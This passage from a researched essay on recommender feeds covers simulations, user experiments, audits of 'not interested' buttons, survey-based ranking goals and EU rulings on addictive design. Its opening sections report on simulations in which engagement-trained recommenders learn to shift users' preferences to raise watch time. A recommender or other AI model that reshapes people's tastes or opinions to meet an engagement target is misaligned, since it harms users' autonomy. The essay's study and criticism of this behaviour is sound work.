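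The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting engagement as slightly lower, but the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%. A company like Kuaishou, where a 1.6% rise in watch time counts as a large gain, would find a loss that size unacceptable. The loss on a real platform might be much smaller, since the researchers designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would greatly increase engagement.

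Neither baseline is ideal. If a system had to preserve people's initial tastes, learning to like opera would count as a fault. A random feed also influences people, and it is a strange baseline because no one lives among randomly chosen videos. Ideally, the researchers would compare against how a person's tastes would develop if she could see and consider everything available, but nobody can observe that. They accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes, and they treat a large departure from the baselines as a reason to investigate.

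All three teams assumed that recommendations change what people want, then studied how a system would respond. Their simulations are good evidence that shifting users' preferences can increase engagement, and that ordinary training methods can produce a system that does this. They can't show how easily real people's preferences change, or whether any company's feed has learned to exploit this. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

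### Ratings that follow the prediction

Experiments with people have found some effects. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) reports a modest one. In the study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five stars. Most also saw a fake prediction of how much they would like it. Those who saw a prediction of 4.5 stars before watching gave the episode 3.48 on average, those who saw 1.5 gave it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

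The researchers then built a real recommender and raised or lowered its predictions by up to 1.5 stars. In one test, 61 people each rated 40 jokes while seeing a predicted rating for each joke. Changing a prediction by one star moved people's ratings about 0.35 stars in the same direction. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the journal article on these experiments, concludes that the displayed rating acts as an anchor when people construct their preferences.

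It is less clear whether the predicted rating changed how much people enjoyed the programme. It had about the same effect when they saw it after the episode, too late to influence how they felt while watching. It probably affected how they turned a vague impression into a number of stars. People were not just copying any figure in front of them, because the prediction had no significant effect when the researchers said it came from an early test system. The experiments measured one rating right after one viewing, so they don't show a lasting change in taste. Short-video feeds also don't display a predicted rating.

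The finding matters more for proposals to ask users what they want. If people's ratings drift towards the system's predictions, the system will look more accurate than it is and will learn from the distorted ratings. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* reports that an attempt to correct such ratings afterwards with software was "very problematic", most likely because the effect varies so much between users and items.

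### Political opinions on YouTube and X

Researchers have measured changes in political opinion more than changes in taste. Opinions differ from tastes, but they matter at least as much to a person's autonomy, and surveys can track them.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Naijia Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a video site built to resemble YouTube. The site used real YouTube videos and recommendations, which the researchers altered so that some people got a balanced selection and others a slanted one. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' views about policy. This is good evidence against the idea that a few recommended videos can radicalise an ordinary viewer. But the exposure was brief, and small effects would have been hard to detect even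 in a sample of that size.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied a longer exposure on a real platform. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

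Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and somewhat more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. About 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who switched would be more conservative than a randomly chosen person who stayed about 53 times in 100. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party hardly changed.

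Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one ended up with much the same opinions as people who stayed. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also found no political effect from switching to a chronological feed, and many readers took this to mean that the algorithm made no difference. Gauthier and colleagues suggest instead that the algorithm's effects persist after it is switched off.

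The researchers think the lasting effect of X's algorithm is a change in which accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who had switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, and those who did would have kept seeing these activists in a chronological feed after switching the algorithm off.

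This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who switched it off had been using the default feed, whereas those who switched it on had actively chosen the chronological one. The difference in results persisted when the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may have a stronger desire for control and may react differently to the same posts. Switching the algorithm off did not bring back whatever views people may have held before using it, but nobody knows how long the views that changed during the experiment lasted.

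It is also unclear whether the experiment found learning, narrowing or preference shift. Someone who starts following an activist may have found a person she would always have agreed with. But following the activist also changes what she sees from then on, which may shift her opinions. In practice, each of the three effects can lead to the others.

There is no sign that X's system made people more conservative because conservatives were easier to engage, the mechanism the simulations would predict. A system can also change opinions as a side effect of promoting whatever gets the most replies. Which of these happened may not matter much to the person whose opinions changed, but it matters for remedies, because removing the incentive to change people would not prevent side effects.

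The experiment covers one platform in one summer, and X has since rebuilt its ranking. In a similar experiment on taste in music or video, both groups would also have to choose from the same catalogue, without recommendations, after some months on different feeds. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether the groups chose differently because their tastes had changed or because their feeds offered different things.

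### Which changes are objectionable?

Even if such an experiment found a large shift, that would not necessarily mean anyone had been wronged. Other influences shape everyone's tastes, and no one has an original set of preferences that a feed could corrupt. Relatedly, Krueger and colleagues would rather design a system with no incentive to change people's preferences than one with an incentive to preserve them, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

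We can't judge a change in people's tastes just by asking whether they approve of it, because the feed may have produced the approval too. Their earlier views are no better a guide, because people sometimes work to acquire values they don't yet have, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. Someone who takes a music course because she hopes to love opera can't fully appreciate, at the start, why it is worth loving. Christman's condition, that she would not reject how the desire arose if she understood it, doesn't rely solely on the judgment of her earlier or later self.

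The reason for the change matters as well. A good music teacher also changes what her pupils like, and may put them through some dull weeks first, much as the feed in the example put the woman through thirty chair videos. But the teacher chooses pieces because she thinks they are worth hearing, and if a pupil came to love something else just as good she would be pleased. The feed would have led the woman to whichever taste got the most completed views. That might be a fine one, but only by luck. (Whether this also counts as manipulation depends on the definition.)

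In *Recommended Selves*, Étienne Brown argues that recommenders affect people's authenticity, or their capacity to be themselves, for both better and worse. He considers two parts of authenticity: acting on desires you endorse, an idea he takes from Frankfurt, and understanding yourself well enough to know what those desires are.

Brown thinks that current recommenders undermine the first, because behaviour is weak evidence of what people endorse, but that they can help with the second. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and that Spotify had offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". She later realised she was bisexual. Brown compares this to what a perceptive friend can do. Nobody has privileged access to everything about themselves, and a record of behaviour may contain things a person has not told her friends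 or admitted to herself.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to relying on algorithms for self-knowledge. Algorithms generalise from people who resemble you, and he thinks that if you accept their conclusions about you, you are no longer making up your own mind. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted House to ask a question, which she answered herself rather than accepting an algorithm's conclusion.

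A more practical difficulty is that people can misread their feeds. In one of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees a lot of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she has been behaving like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives in response. In fact the system showed her the posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in, so she has changed her life to overcome a trait she never had. House could have made the same mistake about why she saw the playlist, although that would not make her conclusion about herself wrong.

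House's experience is a good argument against the view that a feed should leave people unchanged. Most people can name a band, a hobby or an idea that they found by accident and would not want to give up. The woman may feel that way about chairs. But House benefited because she happened to learn something true from the suggestions, and the system would have made the same suggestions if they had only kept her watching.

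Brown also sees a drawback in giving users more control. If Spotify had asked House what she wanted to hear before suggesting anything, she probably would not have asked for a sapphic playlist.

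## Do user controls and other ranking goals give people more say?

Suppose the woman no longer wants to see furniture. She could swipe past every chair and wait for her recommendations to change, or she could use a setting or button meant for this. Most large services offer at least one, such as a "not interested" button, a list of topics, a reset that clears her history, or a feed sorted by date. Such a tool gives her control over her feed if she can find it, if using it affects what she sees, and if the effect lasts until she changes her mind.

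Stray and colleagues point out that feeling in control is different from having control. Users can be more satisfied when given a placebo control that does nothing, and may not notice even large effects from one that works. Researchers therefore have to test the controls as well as ask users about them.

### Does "not interested" work?

The largest independent test came from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, in 2022. *Does This Button Work?* used data from 22,722 volunteers who added a button to YouTube for rejecting recommendations. Pressing it triggered one of YouTube's own controls, assigned at random. Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, the dislike button 12% and "not interested" 11%. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you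 want*, 39.3% of participants saw no change after using the controls, 27.6% got rid of the unwanted videos, and 23% got rid of them only temporarily.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result using simulated users. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. Pressing "not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, more than any other method. No method had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

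The two results can be reconciled because the studies differed in two ways. The simulated users rejected unwanted videos every time, whereas Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they liked and may have watched other videos much like the ones they had rejected. The teams also measured different things. Mozilla looked for videos similar to a rejected one, while Liu and colleagues looked for any videos on the same topic. The button probably works for someone who presses it every time and never clicks on the topic again, but probably does much less for everyone else.

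A newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested TikTok's mobile app. The researchers found a way to copy an account's viewing history, so they could make identical accounts behave differently and compare their feeds. They copied an account that had watched cooking videos. Cooking then made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching those videos, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that pressed "not interested". The last figure was about as low as for an account that had never shown any interest in cooking. The copies that pressed "not interested" had watched each cooking video first, so the button apparently outweighed the viewing.

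Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting, and the button worked better than skipping in 10 of them. In the final stage, some accounts stopped objecting and began to watch the topic again. The topic returned in 11 of 15 trials when the account had previously only skipped the videos, and in 5 when it had used the button.

The researchers call this a relapse, which fits someone trying to give up betting. But someone who has started to enjoy cooking again would want the feed to show her more of it, and her behaviour would look the same. A system that learns from behaviour can't serve both people. A topic block that stayed in place until the user lifted it, whatever she watched, would suit the gambler much better.

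She would also have to find the "not interested" option. On TikTok, it sits in the share menu or appears after a long press on the video. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults about YouTube, and 44% did not know that it had a "not interested" option. Among those who did know, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations.

### Few people touch the settings

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users adjust their ranking, apart from choosing whom to follow. The paper is based on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, and is the best account of what companies know about their own controls. A defender of engagement could take this low usage as a sign that people are content with their feeds.

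A test at Meta suggests that low use of a control is weak evidence of what users want. When users had to turn on a setting that hides the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When Meta hid the numbers by default and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden. If the two groups were alike, about a third of users would keep whichever setting they were given. The test also suggests that people will use a control when they care about the result and can find it, because the other 65% brought the numbers back. One platform told the workshop that it had raised the use of its controls as much as tenfold by, for example, prompting people or putting the control on each post.

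A better objection is that controls make users do the work. One of Mozilla's volunteers complained that "you routinely have to prune things away". In Meta's internal surveys, young people said that trying to change their notification settings was overwhelming. Someone who rejects videos one at a time is doing the company's filtering for it, and there are always more videos to reject.

Feedback from a few users can still improve the feed for many others. In 2022 Facebook used people's dismissals of posts to predict what others would dislike, and ranked posts partly by that prediction. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But people who press such buttons are not typical, and some do it strategically. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users who reported posts to help a cause.

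### Sorting by date

A chronological feed is the simplest alternative to engagement ranking. It gives users a clear kind of control, because what they see depends on whom they follow and when those people post. European law now requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling.

People use chronological feeds less than ranked ones. In experiments in 2020, a roughly chronological feed cut time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Use might fall because people prefer the ranked feed, which companies take these figures to prove, or merely because a chronological feed is easier to put down. The figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. Opt-out rates are a little more informative. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1%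 and 10% of users had left the algorithmic feed, though they too had to change a default setting to do so.

In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the normal ranking demoted low-quality posts as well as promoting engaging ones. Sorting by date also favours whoever posts most often, and it makes little sense on a service like Netflix or Spotify, where hardly anyone cares what was added that day. A chronological feed is a useful alternative for people who distrust the ranked one, but it is a rather blunt way to specify what they want to see.

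### Autoplay, friction and planning ahead

The earlier finding that recommendations can both weaken and support people's sense of control on YouTube comes from Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*. They asked 120 American users to name three things about the mobile app that made them feel most in control of their time on it, and three that made them feel least in control. The table covers the features that users mentioned at least 15 times.

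| Feature | Mentions | Share that described less control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Watch history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
| Play controls | 24 | 12% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

People felt in control when they had planned ahead. Several users said the end of a playlist was a good place to stop, and "Watch later" let them save a tempting video instead of watching it immediately. More accurate recommendations would fix only part of what they disliked. Irrelevant recommendations always made them feel less in control, but relevant ones also did about half the time, because people found them hard to turn down.

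One user explained that she pressed "not interested" on YouTube videos that tempted her but weren't educational. YouTube had no button for "I would like this, but don't show it to me", so she had to misreport her interests to get the recommendations she wanted on reflection.

These answers describe how participants felt, and participants may have described themselves too favourably. They cited willpower 28 times as a reason for being in control and once as a reason for not being in control. They were also heavy users, who spent a median of 101 minutes a day on YouTube.

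Lukoff and colleagues then held design sessions with 13 other users, who sketched changes and judged mock-ups. They wanted more control when they imagined coming to YouTube for something specific, such as a recipe, but preferred to let the app take over when they wanted to relax. This counts against any remedy that makes people choose all the time. The woman who opened the app at ten o'clock wanted to be entertained but also wanted to stop after five minutes, so she might have been happy deciding only when to stop and leaving the choice of videos to the app.

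Few experiments have tested changes to the interface. Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had some of 76 American Netflix users switch autoplay off, and found that this shortened their sessions and reduced their daily viewing. Participants were split on whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its convenience. The result supports the suspicion that removing a stopping point keeps people watching, although Netflix differs from a short-video feed.

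The opposite approach is to add a stopping point, which designers call friction. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026), a lab study of YouTube Shorts, reports that a live view of one's own face interrupts mindless scrolling. Its 84 participants, in four groups of 21, used a phone with a specially built app and could watch as much as they liked within half an hour. This would plausibly work once, but it is unclear whether anybody would leave such a feature switched on for a month.

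TikTok's time-limit prompt hardly changed how long teenagers watched, while the limits that adults set for themselves in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cut use by 16%. The groups and apps differed, but the adults had also set their limits a day ahead, whereas a reminder in the middle of a session reaches people when they are tired and already failing to stop.

### Asking in words

Buttons and limits let a user refuse things. It is harder for her to ask for something, since "fewer arguments and more long videos about history" doesn't correspond to any button. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a way to add such a request to an ordinary ranking score:

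new score = engagement score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

Here w sets how much the request counts against everything the system has inferred from behaviour.

A large language model could estimate the second term by reading the request and judging each item, but doing this for millions of items at every request would be far too slow. Carroll and colleagues therefore had language models invent requests and rate how well films fitted them, which gave 220,000 examples. They used these to train a faster model that turns a request into one list of numbers and each film into another, then multiplies the lists together to estimate the fit. Because the system can prepare the films' numbers in advance, a new request needs only one quick calculation, and the system can search the whole catalogue. This matters to someone whose feed has narrowed, because if the early stages have discarded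 all the jazz, reordering the remaining items can't restore it.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the system. Each spent eight minutes using genre and decade filters to look for films, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests. They answered questions on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Filters only | With written requests | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
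| Feeling of control | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the films | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Films already seen | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| Films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% | No |

The researchers conclude that the method gives people more control without reducing engagement. The claim about control is well supported for film lovers with a task to do, and Lukoff's participants also wanted control when they had a task. The evidence on engagement is weaker. With 19 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate fall in likes, and it did not measure viewing time or whether anyone came back. The researchers also set w so high that the request almost entirely determined the ranking, and a company that depends on engagement for revenue would probably choose a lower value.

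Written requests are limited because people can ask only for what they can think of, as the case of Ellie House showed. One participant who noticed this began with a detailed request, decided that "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want", and deliberately made it vaguer.

Companies have begun to release tools of this kind. In December 2025 Instagram started to show people the topics it had inferred for their Reels and let them add or remove some, which is close to del Valle and Lara's proposal that users should be able to read and correct their profiles. In February 2026 Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced "Dear Algo", which changes a user's feed for three days after she posts publicly about what she wants to see more or less of. This suits someone who wants more basketball during the finals, but not someone who wants fewer dieting videos permanently and would prefer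 to keep that private.

Bluesky, a smaller network, goes further by letting outsiders build whole feeds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes two tools, Graze and SkyFeed, that let people write their own ranking rules and share the resulting feeds. Most users will never write a rule, but they can pick a feed someone else has made and switch away from it without leaving the network. This gives them a range of options that really differ, which Raz thought autonomy needed.

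### Adding "worth my time" to the score

All these tools leave the default feed unchanged, and most people will stay on it. The other approach is to change the goal used to rank that feed.

In the earlier example of three videos, B ranked first when comments had a weight of 10, and C, the video people were most likely to like, came last. Suppose the company also asks a sample of users whether a video was worth their time, trains a model to predict the answer, and adds the prediction to the score with a weight of 1.

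| Video | Engagement score | Predicted "worth my time" | New score | New score with a weak survey model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| B | 1.25 | 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

C now leads, although nobody's behaviour has changed. It would lead if the weight on the survey answer were anything above about 0.81, and below that B would still lead.

The last column shows why this is harder in practice. Platforms can ask only a tiny share of users about a tiny share of videos, so the model has little training data. One company told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. A well-calibrated model this weak will predict close to the average for every video. In the table its predictions vary only a fifth as much, at 0.41, 0.37 and 0.53, and B comes first again. The company could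 put C back in first place by raising the weight above about 4, but this would also magnify the model's mistakes.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Workshop participants said that it is hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has at times offered mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding", to spread the answers out. People answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?".

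Surveys are still useful. Their answers are a weak signal about any one video, but they contain information that clicks don't. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys in some form. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

### A better signal or a different goal?

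A company can add a term to its ranking score without changing its goal. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish among the weights in a ranking formula, the measures a company uses to decide whether to launch a change, and the figures it uses to judge its own performance. A team can put "worth my time" into the formula, but if managers keep the change only when it raises the number of sessions, the goal is still sessions. They would drop a survey-based term that made people happier without bringing them back.

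In an experiment at Meta, Bakhshi and colleagues raised the score of videos after which users would probably say they were likely to return for more, and lowered the score of videos after which they probably wouldn't. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, about a fifth of the gain from the best improvement to Reels. Presses of "not interested" fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.36%. Users were probably a little better off, but the question they answered was about coming back. Since "worth your time" answers had not helped to predict who would return, a company that cares only about retention would have had little reason to use them.

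The Knight-Georgetown Institute's report *Better Feeds* (March 2025) proposes changing the ranking goal itself. According to Marchionini, in *Recommender Systems Should Drive Feeds That Consider Long-term Value to People*, it recommends ranking by survey answers, by measures of quality such as a source's reputation, and by "bridging", which favours posts that get positive responses from people who usually disagree. It recommends making such feeds the default. It also calls for companies to disclose the data and weights they use and the measures by which they judge their product teams, and to run much longer experiments.

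The length of an experiment can change which ranking appears better. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube gave lower rankings to videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like, people were watching 0.5% less after three weeks, but by the third month viewing had recovered and was above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse by removing many of the quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, which in both cases would have led them to choose the ranking that produced less engagement in the long run.

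Long experiments are still rare. Most platforms keep no comparison group for longer than a business quarter, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, and they often tie promotions and bonuses to engagement. An engineer whose performance review is in December has little reason to propose a change that will look bad until March. If these incentives block changes that would eventually benefit the company, some of what critics object to isn't in the company's interest, and it could fix those problems just by waiting longer to judge changes.

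### What would companies lose?

A focus on the long run would not resolve every conflict between companies and users. The essay *ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that executives care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. A company may therefore welcome changes that serve users' interests and also improve retention. Conflict remains over changes that help users but lower retention, such as letting people leave a feed when they meant to and not prompting them to return.

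Small losses in viewing matter to a large platform. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), about two months of improvements to Netflix's recommender led to a 0.21% increase in the number of days on which people watched something. At that rate, a redesign that reduced viewing days by 1% would undo most of a year's improvements. In *WatchLens* (2026), an experiment with 30 students on a purpose-built video site, people stayed longer when the next videos resembled the current one than when they were varied. A company that offers more variety should therefore expect shorter sessions, at least at first.

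How much user controls and other ranking goals matter depends on how a company earns its money. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds the most inventive feed design at companies that do not rely on ordinary advertising, such as the dating app Hinge, which asks users how their dates went. Pinterest sells advertising but also uses surveys. Social Media Today quotes Pinterest's chief executive as worrying that ranking by engagement alone can surface the "car crash we can't look away from".

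Public broadcasters have the most freedom to choose a goal other than engagement. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, tested five ways of choosing videos for 109,318 users of ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster, over two weeks: three personalised systems, a fixed list of highlights chosen by editors, and a random selection. Besides getting people to watch, they wanted to recommend more of the catalogue, rely less on hits and offer variety.

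The oldest and simplest of the personalised systems did best on most measures. People clicked on 3.87% of its recommendations, against 1.20% for the editors' list, and it recommended 78.6% of the catalogue, against the editors' 3.6%. The editors' list never changed during the test, which probably hurt its results. The system also relied less on popular programmes than the other personalised systems did, so engagement and public value conflicted less than Hauck and colleagues had expected. But it offered the least variety of all five, so a broadcaster that values variety would still have to give it a weight and accept some loss on other measures. The test did not measure whether viewers thought the programmes had been worth watching.

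### Who decides what is better?

The objection that redesign is paternalist applies most strongly, among these proposals, to quality scores. When YouTube decides that a video is trashy, an employee or paid rater has judged other people's taste. There may be good reasons for the judgement, especially with false health advice, but a viewer who enjoys tabloid videos can fairly complain that nobody consulted her.

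Surveys let users do the judging, but the company still chooses the question. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the phrase "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Users then appear to have a say in something the company had already decided.

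Still, engagement ranking also reflects choices made without asking users, such as giving a comment a weight of 10. A company that replaces one guess about what people want with a better one is not overriding them. Ignoring an explicit choice does override them, even in a hard case such as a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos, and it needs a much stronger justification than changing the weights does.

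Defaults fall somewhere between user controls and other ranking goals. If a third of people keep whichever feed they are given, making a long-term feed the default would decide for them, just as an engagement default does now. The long-term default would be easier to defend if people could switch back in one tap and the company told them plainly what each feed rewards.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could let users set how much weight their requests get relative to their behaviour. A user could then give her late-night swipes no influence, or leave their influence high because she likes being surprised. Most people would probably never change the setting, so the company would still have to choose the default.

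## What do regulators and courts now require?

A company that picks the default feed decides, in practice, what most of its users see. Until recently it could pick almost any default. European regulators now challenge some of those choices, American juries and state legislatures have begun to do so on behalf of minors, and China has regulated recommenders since 2022. Much of this was still unsettled at the start of December 2026, when the EU's findings against TikTok and Meta were preliminary and its two laws on addictive design were only proposals.

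### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Four of its duties matter most for recommenders.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. This is the closest the Act comes to protecting autonomy for its own sake. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 excludes practices already covered by the EU's consumer and data protection laws. Those laws cover much of how companies treat their customers, so it is unclear how much Article 25 adds. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for a deceptive blue tick, which suggested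 that X had verified an account when the owner had only paid for it.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use, and why some criteria count for more than others. A platform can probably comply without publishing the weight it gives each criterion. If it tells users that it shows them videos they are likely to interact with, they still don't know whether a comment counts twice as much as a like or ten times as much.

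Article 38 requires only the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests or behaviour. A feed sorted by date or a list of what is popular in the country would satisfy this.

Articles 34 and 35 also apply only to the largest platforms, which must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year and take steps to reduce them. The risks include harm to minors, to public health and to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute to each. The Act does not explicitly define addictive design, as Negreiro and Anaç note, but its introductory recitals mention interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addiction.

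### The Dutch case on a lasting choice

In 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over how Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling. The option was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when a user reopened them. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the alternative easy to reach and to keep a user's choice of feed after they close the app. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The judge held that a choice that does not last conflicts with the Digital Services Act's aim of giving people real autonomy and control over what they see.

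The order is a quick, provisional ruling from summary proceedings, and it covers only users in the Netherlands. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the Commission and EU regulators should settle such questions, not national courts. The Act doesn't specify how long a choice must last, so Meta had some room to argue. But if the choice resets at every visit, a user has to repeat it each time she opens the app, and the company's default applies whenever she forgets.

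### TikTok, Facebook and Instagram in 2026

The European Commission has relied on the duty to assess and reduce risks in its cases about attention. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had disregarded how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's safeguards too weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

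TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge it by every means available (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. It accused Meta of designing the two apps to put users' brains on autopilot, and told it to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, according to *EU*, a news story for The Next Web (Stanciuc, 2026). Under that wording, users could turn the features back on. Meta was given a formal chance to reply. If the Commission confirms the findings, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion.

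The findings of 6 November concern TikTok's ranking itself. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that Commission officials described them as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the alleged fault, which is that the more users interact with one kind of video, the more of it they get, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as people showing what they eat in a day. One such video may be harmless, but the officials think hundreds in a row can harm a vulnerable viewer.

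According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the press release at length, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer, stop using viewing time as an indicator, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

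Without watch time, TikTok could still rank videos by plenty of other engagement, such as likes and comments. In the earlier example of three videos, when a comment has a weight of 2, video A leads with a score of 0.92, of which 0.80 comes from watch time. Without watch time, A scores 0.12, B scores 0.17 and C scores 0.22, so C, the video people are most likely to like, moves from last place to first. But if a comment has a weight of 10, B leads with or without watch time, because people are likely to comment on it. Dropping one measure of engagement could give the others more influence. Asking TikTok to put explicit preferences first would do more for autonomy, since a user's statement that she is tired of dieting videos would outweigh her having watched another one.

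Outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. The officials told reporters they had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, but they are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests. They believe pressing "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while. This is more pessimistic than the independent audit by Kaplan and colleagues suggests.

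These findings are preliminary, and the companies can inspect the Commission's file and reply. Cecilia Isola, a researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, expects the process to take time, as earlier cases took a year or more.

### Two proposals on addictive design

In the autumn the Commission proposed two laws that explicitly name "addictive design". Fernandes and Palumbo point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

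Article 9 of the KIDS Act, a proposal from September, would ban companies from designing or running social media and video platforms in ways "intended or likely" to draw minors into compulsive or excessive use, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*. Examples include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to pull minors back, rewards for posting, and mechanisms like streaks that punish a missed day. The proposal would also forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that this provision came directly from the TikTok investigation.

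Because the rule includes the words "or likely", a regulator would not have to prove that anyone at the company meant to exploit teenagers. The rule could therefore cover notification software that has learned on its own the hour when teenagers are most vulnerable.

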